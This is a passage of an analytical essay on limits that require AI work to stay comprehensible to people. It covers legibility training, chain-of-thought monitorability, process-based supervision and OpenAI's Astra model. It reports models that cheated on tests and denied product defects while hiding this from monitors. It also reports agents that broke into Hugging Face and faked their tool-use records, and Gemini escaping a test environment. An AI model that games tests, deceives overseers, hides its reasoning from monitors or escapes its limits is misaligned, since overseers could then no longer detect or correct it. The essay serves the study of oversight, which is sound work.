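Over the rounds, the human judges became faster and more accurate at assessing the helpful prover's solutions, even though the small model, not the judges, had taken part in training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before any of this training. They were also correct much more often, though less often than those of the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

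Another drawback was that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as the rounds went on, though this finding came from a pilot study with some design flaws. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, so a company that trained a model this way would have to make sure that nobody could activate the sneaky one.

"Legibility" in this study means only that a reader can tell whether a solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly leave out how the prover arrived at it. They suggest that a model could avoid the tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for people to check. That may be enough in mathematics, but it isn't enough for the agent that pays suppliers, because its overseer wants to know why it chose an account. The training also relied on problems with known answers.

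### Training the text to give the answer away

Anwar and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, needs neither known answers nor a verifier. It rewards a model when its chain of thought makes its own answer more predictable. The model attempts the same question *x* several times, producing chains of thought *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, each followed by an answer. The reward for attempt *i*, with answer *o*ᵢ, is

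(1 / length of *o*ᵢ) × [log P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log (average over *k* of P(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))].

The first probability is how likely the answer is after its own chain of thought, and the average is taken over its probabilities after each attempt's chain of thought, including its own. Suppose there are four attempts and the answer is a single token. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other three, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.5 after each of the four chains of thought, the choice of chain made no difference and the reward is zero.

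A model rewarded for reasoning that makes its answer predictable could earn the reward by using a secret code. Anwar and colleagues discourage the model from giving old words new meanings by penalising changes in what it does after any given chain of thought. Because no monitor takes part in the training, the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. The method also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, since an overseer gains little from making the clearest ones clearer.

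The researchers tried the new training on three models whose reasoning earlier training had damaged. One was a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason more briefly, which had left gaps in its written reasoning. Its score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The other two models had learned to misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning. One wrote programs that cheated on tests, and the other denied product defects to customers.

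| | Programming model | Customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour before the new training | 86.3% | 55.6% |
| Misbehaviour after | 26.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of it that a monitor caught before | 1.4% | 39.5% |
| Share that a monitor caught after | 37.4% | 93.1% |

Both models misbehaved less, although they were not rewarded for doing so. In the programming model, this was mostly because the training favoured chains of thought that already led to correct programs. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating programs, which would be a poor result if it were the only safeguard.

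The gains were smaller on undamaged models. For one set of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of a small model's reasoning predicted whether the response would be unsafe with 60.5% accuracy before the training and 70.2% after. Guessing would give 50%. In GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning chains with at least one consequential passage rose from 42% to about 45%, a difference well within the margin of error, while the chains became over 60% longer.

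The drawback therefore differs from the one Kirchner and colleagues found. The models trained for brevity were as accurate as before on other tasks, or more so, but their reasoning was longer, which takes more time and computing power. However, the prover's readers had to spot errors, while Anwar and colleagues mostly tested whether a monitor could predict behaviour. Anwar and colleagues used deliberately damaged models, and say that nobody has yet shown the same gains for failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

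### A by-product that developers have begun to protect

Developers had models write out their reasoning because it made the models more capable. The reasoning's readability was a bonus that came from the structure of the transformer and the human text that models learn from, neither of which developers chose for the sake of oversight. The title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on models trained with checkable answers, describes the situation well.

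Since then, OpenAI has committed not to train directly on the chains of thought of its leading models and, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, has reported how well models control their reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the company's test data for others to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish such tests, but practice is uneven. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

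Developers can also break such a commitment unintentionally. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

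These measures mainly protect the chain of thought from pressure to look good, which helps keep it an accurate record of the model's reasoning. They do much less to ensure that the model still needs to write its reasoning down. A company could keep its promise never to grade a chain of thought, publish every test, and still release a model that does most of its difficult thinking unseen, because its initial training had made it capable enough to do so.

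To make readable reasoning a deliberate limit, a developer would have to set a maximum on how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and withhold any model that exceeds it. Neither OpenAI's commitment nor the requests by Korbak and colleagues include such a maximum, so for now readable reasoning is mostly a by-product, and it is becoming less readable. Developers do have some choice in this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one, though it uses more computing power. A company that paid for that extra computing power to keep the reasoning readable would be accepting a limit on purpose.

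## What the limit gives up in capability

A comprehensibility limit may put some abilities out of reach, however much a company spends on computing power, if those abilities depend on knowledge that nobody can explain in a way people can follow. How much capability is lost depends on how much useful knowledge is like this, and on whether people have another way to tell good results from bad ones.

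### Knowledge with no short explanation

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that developers can have any two of the following but not all three: a model that outperforms people at a task, a faithful transcript of how it did so, and a transcript that people can read. If a capable model's transcript is faithful, people won't be able to follow all of it. If the transcript is both faithful and readable, the model is reasoning with people's own fallible concepts, which limit its performance. If a very capable model's transcript is readable, it will be a simplified or misleading account of what the model did.

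Gwern's main example is a chess endgame table, which lists the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. Tables for up to seven pieces cover more than 400 trillion positions, and looking at one every second would take about 13 million years. A player can say that a move brings the rook into play, but no collection of such remarks would reproduce the table. Gwern compares this to a container of gas, which people can describe by saying that it is hot or by following the path of every molecule, with no description in between.

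Gwern also mentions that AlphaGo and its successor chose the same moves as human experts more often as they improved, but less often once they had surpassed the experts. If other abilities develop in the same way, a comprehensibility limit will give up little capability until AI reaches roughly human level, and more with each improvement after that.

The endgame table is an extreme case, because it is little more than a list of facts. Other discoveries are hard to make but easy to follow, such as a short proof that nobody had thought of. A model might also outperform people by taking many more steps than they have time for, with each step still readable. Gwern claims that short transcripts can't hold the work most tasks need, which leaves open how much a very long one could hold.

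The three-way choice is also a bigger problem for some limits than for others. A limit on written reasoning needs a faithful transcript, but a limit on the reasons for actions needs only a good reason that the overseer can see, even if the model found the idea another way. Similarly, a mathematician can guess a theorem first and prove it afterwards.

Chess players trust endgame tables without understanding the entries. A program builds the table by starting from every possible checkmate and working backwards one move at a time, and anyone who knows the rules can follow that procedure. Players can therefore have a good reason to play the move in the table even when nobody can explain why it works.

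One reader replied to Gwern that faithful, readable work at human level might be enough for now. The reader thought people would eventually want superhuman AI but could do a huge amount of AI safety research without it. This reply was easier to accept when AI had not yet surpassed people at most intellectual work. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, so developers who followed the reader's advice would be giving up abilities they already had.

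### Steps that an auditor cannot reward

Under Karnofsky's arrangement, an auditor rates some of the AI's proposals before anyone carries them out. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes three kinds of useful action in everyday work that the AI would fail to learn this way, even if the training worked exactly as intended.

Some steps make sense only to somebody who knows the project well. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to know a lot about the design so far, metallurgy and aerospace engineering to recognise that. Confirming that the question is reasonable isn't enough. Because the AI optimises for the auditor's approval and not for the quality of the aircraft, the auditor has to be able to tell that this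 proposal helps and that perhaps a million similar ones don't.

Auditors could retrace the project up to that point, but this would soon take a lot of work. Suppose the design takes 10,000 steps, and auditors check 100 of them at random. If each audit means repeating a tenth of the work done so far, the audits will take about five times as much work as the design. An auditor who stayed with the project throughout would have less to retrace, but she would also see how earlier proposals turned out, which could let those results back into the training.

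The AI would also be bad at resolving its own uncertainty. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing a cheaper lidar reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal limit on the intensity of certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile if the AI really doesn't know, but it may know already and be asking because careful-sounding proposals get good ratings. The auditor can work out whether she would be uncertain herself, but the AI may have learned the answer earlier in the project, or may be missing something she knows from experience. Training will therefore favour research that looks useful to the auditor over research that tells the AI what it needs to know. Byrnes notes that good enough interpretability tools would solve this problem by showing whether the AI was uncertain.

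The third loss is good actions whose reasons no person can see, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. Byrnes expects thorough audits with AI help to reduce this loss but not eliminate it. He allows that people may want to rule out such actions, but still counts their absence as a loss.

### A tax that might have no upper bound

Byrnes concludes that the alignment tax would be very large and "potentially infinite", meaning that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. More money and computing power would not help, because the AI would never learn how to find the information it needed.

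This conclusion depends on Byrnes's assumption that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, building a model of the world and using reward to work out which thoughts and actions are worthwhile. If reward has to teach such an AI almost everything about getting things done, it will not learn useful habits that the auditor can't recognise. Byrnes warns that his conclusion might not apply to language models. They begin by imitating human writing, so a model trained on a lot of engineering correspondence may ask the bolt supplier a good question simply because engineers do. He also thought in 2023 that the tax might be zero or negative for the AI of the time, and he worried that there were good counterarguments he had not tried hard enough to find.

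The few measurements available do not establish how much capability the limit gives up. MONA's agent wrote better programs than the ordinary agent, Heath's agent did what he intended in only 11.9% of games after very little training, and the game between a prover and a checker reduced accuracy somewhat in primary-school arithmetic. None of these experiments involved a long project in which the AI had to find things out for itself.

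Another commentator accepted that requiring a supervisor to understand everything would sacrifice a huge amount of capability, but pointed out that organisations already make this sacrifice with people. They plausibly lose most of what their most capable staff could achieve, and often decide that the alternative is worse. A bank, for example, may forbid its best trader from making any trade that the risk department can't follow, even though some of those trades would be very profitable.

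Byrnes objects that no manager supervises staff the way Karnofsky proposes. He thinks an employee who wants the project to succeed could probably make every step clear to the boss, although it would be annoying. An AI trained only on audits has no such wish, and if the auditor can't see which step is useful, nothing in the training leads the AI to take it.

His estimate of the lost capability therefore applies to one way of imposing a comprehensibility limit. Developers could instead train an AI on results and then require it to explain each action before taking it, as the bank does with its trader. This should reduce capability much less, but it gives up the protection Karnofsky wanted against an AI that learns to grab money and influence.

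### What the designers of MONA expect to lose

Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. It won't learn strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. They describe a trade-off between an AI's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of people's evidence that its actions will do good. Their method gives developers another option within this trade-off, but they don't say which option is right.

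According to the paper, the choice depends on how much good or harm new strategies could do, and on how likely the AI is to learn each kind. Suppose an AI offers a city ten plans that nobody understands. Nine would each bring benefits worth £10 million, and the tenth would do £100 million of damage. If the city can't tell them apart and accepts them all, it loses £10 million, so it does better to refuse them all. If the tenth plan would do only £50 million of damage, the city would gain £40 million by accepting them all, and a limit that made it refuse would cost it that amount. But because nobody understands the plans, the city would have to guess how many were harmful and how much harm they could do.

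Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when people can't measure results well and don't trust themselves to judge the safety of the steps along the way. They did not generally recommend it for the AI of early 2025, except when a developer cares greatly about some safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures, and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training an AI against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which can leave resistant bacteria behind.

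### Could people check a plan to save the world?

If people could understand everything they needed from AI, they could do without the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they can't. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers what it would take to make the world safe from dangerous AI, and argues that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to do it:

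1. A powerful AI considers options that people don't, so they can't go through all the possibilities themselves.
2. Its outputs take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell by inspecting an output whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people can't already carry out the plan unaided, the AI must know something they don't, at the very least that this series of actions leads to the result they want.

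Therefore, people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

Yudkowsky adds that if people can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. They could not do this with an equally clever person who was trying to fool them. On this view, a comprehensibility limit would rule out the task for which he thinks people most need powerful AI.

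Christiano thinks the claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If so, the third step of the argument doesn't support the conclusion. When an AI knows something that people don't, people may still be able to see that it is right once it tells them. For example, researchers who could not have invented a new solar cell could measure how much power it produces. They would also need to know that the AI had not faked the data or tampered with the instruments.

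Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard when he speaks of understanding all the effects of an action. Most comprehensibility limits require only that the overseer can see how the plan is supposed to work. But that lower standard allows the hidden harm that worries him, because an AI that wanted to fool its overseer could choose a plan with a clear benefit and put the harm among the effects that nobody had examined.

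John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking is generally easy. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he suggests that the intuition that it is comes from thinking about NP, roughly the class of mathematical problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. These problems are easy to check by definition. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, whoever suggested it and for whatever reason. Most people buying a refrigerator have no such test, because they can't write down exactly what would make one refrigerator better than another.

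Checking something is sometimes harder than making it. Anyone who can program can write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a single word. But no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Writing is easier because the writer can keep to programs they understand, while the checker has to handle any program.

A comprehensibility limit makes an AI's output easier to check by restricting what it may produce. For example, a company might accept only programs in which the number of times each loop runs is set in advance. The company could then easily confirm that a program stops, but it would have to reject many good programs that stop for subtler reasons. Even if Yudkowsky is right that people could not check a powerful AI's unrestricted output, they might be able to check what it produced under such a rule. But nobody has shown that a plan to make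 the world safe from dangerous AI could satisfy a rule of this kind.

### Proofs that people trust before they understand them

In 2026, people gained a great deal in mathematics from AI reasoning that they couldn't follow. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of AI results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns a problem in which many constraints have to hold at once. The conjecture is roughly that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find.

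The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it contained 372 major results and that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood yet by anyone. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She described the proof's central method as "some alien craziness" and thought the paper was so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component was supposed to do, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

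Mathematicians could still trust the result because OpenAI had also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a computer language for writing and checking proofs. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the permitted axioms and what the proof has already established. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and however elegant or strange the argument is.

Only some of the 372 results came with Lean proofs. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese article about the race to prove the conjecture, reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and corrected 14 more because of a mistake with a plus or minus sign. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on such a mistake, unless the mistake was in the statement of the theorem.

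The same article gives a rough idea of what mathematicians would have lost under a comprehensibility limit. Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, had spent seven years on questions related to the Unique Games Conjecture. In September he and two doctoral students hurried to publish a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, because they had heard that OpenAI was about to announce something. If AI had been limited to arguments mathematicians could follow, the field would probably have had only the weaker theorem that autumn, with a proof that its authors could explain.

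The loss might not have been permanent. Moshkovitz thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural method, and she expects people to learn a lot from the existing one. The weakest form of the limit would require only that people can follow the work once someone explains it, so it might only have delayed the theorem until a good explanation was available.

Approval in foresight, where overseers reward only the steps that look promising to them, could have done more damage. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation on its data if it could consult the right table of ordinary information. A proof in the October release showed that it can, which was the opposite of what most researchers expected. Overseers who shared that expectation might well have trained the AI to look for a proof of the wrong answer.

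In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof shows that one such sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper, so a mathematician could master the paper without having followed the proof that Lean checked. The papers also include results that the Lean proof doesn't cover, such as that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, and anyone who wants to confirm those has to understand the arguments.

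Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) therefore begins with the question of whether the statement matches the standard conjecture, with no hidden extra assumptions.

梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, cites an audit of five widely used collections of Lean problems that produced 4,833 findings. These included false statements, vacuously true theorems, and unreliable axioms, all of which had passed the machine's checks. The article also repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that Lean verifies the formal statement, not whether it expresses what its author intended.

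People who rely on Lean have therefore kept a small comprehensibility limit. They have to understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checker, but they can leave the proof to the machine. Similarly, a doctor can understand the trial of the new drug without understanding the drug. Lean gives better assurance than a trial because it checks the entire proof, while a trial estimates how a drug will work in future patients.

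### Where the limit is worth its cost

If the city with ten plans could test each one perfectly, it would accept the nine good ones, reject the bad one and gain £90 million. Requiring that people also understand the plans would cost it the full £90 million and prevent no damage, because the test already catches the bad plan. Mathematics with machine-checked proofs is close to this situation. AI can find results there that people can't, and requiring people to understand the proofs would add little protection against false results.

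A correct result can still be dangerous. If an AI found a fast way to factor very large numbers, anyone could check its answers by multiplication, and criminals could use the method to break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts. But people could see the danger without understanding the method, so a comprehensibility limit would be a poor defence.

A stronger reason for caution concerns the model that finds the proofs. Lean can verify that a theorem is true, but not what else the model learned while training to prove theorems. If a developer rewards a general-purpose model for accepted proofs and then has it advise a government, the government is relying on a model that was trained on results. The case for lifting the limit in mathematics is therefore strongest for a system that does only mathematics, or for one whose developers have other evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

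Many tasks fall between mathematics and government, in that people can't test everything but can contain the damage. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AI that manages a data centre's workload. Engineers can set safe bounds and let the AI act freely within them, without having to understand its reasons. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such bounds are hard to draw in most of the real world, because there are usually many ways to reach the same result, and a rule that forbids one may leave others open.

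Policy, strategy and research judgment are at the other extreme. Suppose an AI advises a government to reject a peace treaty and gives reasons that nobody can follow. The government can't test the advice or contain the damage if it is wrong, and if war comes, it will never learn what would have happened under the treaty. The limit might deprive the government of excellent advice, but it had no good way to tell that advice from a disastrous mistake or a deliberate deception, so it loses less by ignoring the advice than it would if it could recognise the best of it.

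The limit can still take away a lot of capability here. If Byrnes is right, an AI trained only on an auditor's approval will be poor at finding things out, which strategy and research depend heavily on. A government might do better to let the AI investigate freely, then act only on conclusions that its own analysts could follow from the evidence.

AI safety research includes both kinds of work. An AI might prove that a new system meets a formal definition of safety, and Lean could check every line of the proof. But someone would still have to judge whether the definition covers everything people want from a safe system, and whether the mathematical model in the proof matches the system a company plans to deploy. If an AI assured the company that both were fine, for reasons nobody could follow, the proof would give the company little reason to go ahead.

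## Whether developers would keep to the limit

A company that accepts a comprehensibility limit despite these losses can abandon it a year later, or lose customers to a competitor that never adopted it. Supporters of the limit therefore have to explain why developers would keep to it once it became expensive.

### Why understandable systems drift

When Ought proposed process-based systems in 2022, it called outcome-based training an attractor, meaning a state that developers drift into from many starting points and seldom leave. Developers can start with a system whose parts people understand, then adjust all the parts together to raise a single score for the whole system. Ought expects this end-to-end tuning to improve the score almost every time, but soon nobody can interpret the parts separately.

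A company could lose the limit without anyone deciding to drop it. In the system that searches for studies on iron supplements, one part classifies each study as a randomised trial or not, and another writes the summary. If the company tunes both on users' ratings, and users like clear answers, the first part may start rejecting well-run trials with complicating results because the summary reads better without them. Engineers would still see a box labelled "randomised trial?" in their diagram, but a "no" from that box would now mean something closer to "leave this out".

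Ought's concern had a precedent in computer vision and language processing, where researchers started with structured systems, then replaced them with networks trained end to end, which did much better on the standard tests. Ought also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI leaned towards outcome-based methods even where these worked worse, and that they had better infrastructure for these methods.

Process-based systems might keep to the limit in a similar way. In Ought's story, one part of an advanced system proposes changing some of the system's numbers to improve overall results, and gives its reasoning. Another part, which looks for errors, weighs the costs and benefits and rejects the change because every part is supposed to have a role that makes sense without reference to the overall score.

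Ought admits that far fewer starting points lead to this state. The story covers only one system, so it does nothing about a competitor's. It also assumes a fairly clear line between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't, and tuning may never cross that line in a single step. If a change makes the trial-checker wrong about one more study in 500, its role is as clear as before, but a hundred such changes could make it wrong about one study in five. The company's engineers can also overrule or retrain the part that refuses.

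Ought did not think the limit had to hold perfectly, and expected that a small amount of outcome-based tuning would probably do little harm. It also predicted that problems with early advanced AI would make the case for supervising process clear, and that people would then probably switch to it for the most important uses if it were a realistic alternative.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly, expanded monitoring and strengthened alignment training. It did not announce a switch from rewarding results to approving steps.

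### The Astra case

The nearest thing to a comprehensibility limit at OpenAI was its reliance on readable reasoning. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the case, quotes the report. The report, which cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development, said that the loss of visible reasoning was not necessarily a serious problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers who might take the technique much further.

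In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) explains that a network of this kind, also called a looped transformer, sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Without looping, the imaginary 100-layer network had to write at least nine times during a 1,000-step calculation. If it runs 20 of its layers six times, each pass is equivalent to 200 layers, and it needs to write only four times. If it runs those 20 layers 46 times, it doesn't need to write at all.

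Looped transformers are commercially attractive because they could save money. According to Kahn, studies have found that they can match ordinary transformers while using 50% to 90% less computing power. If that held for leading models, a company that refused to use loops would pay two to ten times as much for the same performance. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on it.

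Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading the agents' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened at Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might adopt the technique and go further.

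Pachocki replied on X about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent a race away from monitoring "kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of OpenAI's present models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) defines depth as how far a model can think before it has to write something down. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not get far in one step, so a model with at most twice its depth must still write out much of its reasoning. Hashim also notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence.

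The figure reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had said the news would be very bad if true. He called the clarification great news, but urged companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and interpretability.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor through its reasoning. The overview calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal and does not mention recurrent depth. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than Sol could. Astra's written reasoning is compressed and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, but it is still generally understandable.

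OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not intentional. In his essay three days after the release, Pachocki attributed the decline to causes unrelated to the network's design. He wrote that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise, that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that better initial training lets them do more without writing their reasoning out.

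Outsiders cannot easily check this explanation. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that something else also contributed, because the decline was steeper than expected from earlier models. Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, questions whether loops are related to hidden reasoning at all.

If OpenAI is right, a ban on recurrent depth would have left Astra almost as hard to monitor as it is now, and a company that stopped making its models more intelligent could hardly stay in business.

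### Promises without a number

In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers only to take monitorability into account, so OpenAI would not have broken a commitment made there by choosing a design that is harder to monitor. The red line Adler had in mind was an expectation many researchers shared, but nobody had written down where it lay.

The system card comes closer to setting a limit. As Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out, OpenAI promises in the card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but doesn't define the limit. The full sentence, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, also allows an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The exception is reasonable, since monitoring is meant to provide that kind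 of evidence. But because the limit has no number, OpenAI could decide how much degradation is too much after seeing how capable its next model is.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to making readable reasoning a principle. He thought it had always been too fragile for long-term safety, and that a strategy built on it was certain to fail eventually. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that this was no reason to break something useful before anyone had a replacement.

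Achiam's argument is a reason not to tie a limit to one technique. If researchers found a better way for people to follow a model's reasons, a developer should be free to use it. But some likely replacements would have an AI decode another model's internal activity, and if people could not follow the decoding, the comprehensibility limit would be gone.

### Scrutability as a condition of progress

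Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) take a firmer position in *Suspicious Minds*, published on 18 November by Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication. They argue that AI must not become less scrutable as it becomes more capable, and that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. The article opens with the year's incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini escaping from an outside company's test environment and hacking several businesses.

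The Hugging Face investigation shows how accountability can depend on readable reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in it, said that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had faked some of the records of their tool use. If they had been able to plan this without writing it down, they could have constructed an elaborate false account, and the investigators would have had much less to check it against.

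The principle is very strict, though, if read literally. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 planted misdeeds by one model and 94 of 100 by its successor. A rule against any loss of scrutability would block the successor, even if it were much better at diagnosing cancer. Because better initial training seems to let models do more without writing out their reasoning, such a rule might block most new models unless developers found some way to compensate.

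*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that developers have to weigh monitorability against other benefits. It makes an exception for techniques that a law might have to ban outright because they are so tempting that any use would start a race. Legislators would have to decide how much loss of monitorability to allow, or which techniques to forbid.

### Keeping control without understanding

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if they can complete it only by getting round the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

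A model could obey both of those rules while pursuing plans that nobody at Microsoft could follow. Its overseers could stop it at any time but might not know when they should. However, a company has less reason to abandon rules of this kind than a comprehensibility limit, because accepting shutdown has almost no drawback until somebody orders one, while the limit may hold the model back on every difficult task.

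### The case for preparing to let go

Some safety researchers expect that developers would not keep to the limit, and would rather plan for what comes after it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI systems become more capable, it becomes "uncompetitive and infeasible" to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. Full deference would mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers, and make the strategic decisions. Much of this work is very hard for people to check.

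Speed is one reason to expect this pressure. The post suggests that AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. At 30 times human speed, they would do a year's research in about 12 days. If the company's staff insisted on understanding all of it, and this took a tenth of the time they would have needed to do the research themselves, the review would add about 36 days. The company would then need about 48 days for work that a less careful competitor would finish in 12.

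Redwood Research also describes a version of an attractor. If the first AI systems that people defer to are aligned and wise enough, they will make the next ones more so, and the situation will remain stable. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. It estimates that AI systems that start out well have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only a month over rivals, though this figure is a judgment rather than a measurement.

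The post says that deferring to AI systems in a rush carries huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. It proposes that people defer to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and that they keep control over long-run questions of value, such as how people should govern the Earth. People could also hand over some tasks and keep doing others themselves.

Most of the post also assumes that developers have already made sure the AI systems are not secretly working against them, which a comprehensibility limit might help them do. Developers would need evidence of this before deferring to the systems, and much of the best evidence now comes from reasoning that people can read. Someone who accepts that developers will defer to AI therefore still has reason to want the limit until then.

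In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed publicly about handing decisions over to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about leaving life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

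Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its story.

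Amodei's distinction is sound, but many important decisions fall between his two cases. Suppose a central bank asks an AI what interest rate to set. The AI is completing a task, and the bank's governors still vote on the answer. If none of them can follow the AI's reasoning and it has usually been right, they will probably approve whatever it recommends. The governors would still be in charge in the sense that everyone in the quarrel defended, but they would have little real authority over interest rates. The argument about steering is that people should keep that authority.

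### Lowering the price

Developers are more likely to keep a limit if they give up little by doing so. Ought makes this point about its own proposal, arguing that the pressure to tune everything for one score weakens as people get better at building process-based systems. Research that reduces what developers must give up for readable reasoning therefore makes them more likely to keep the limit, even if it persuades no one that the limit is important.

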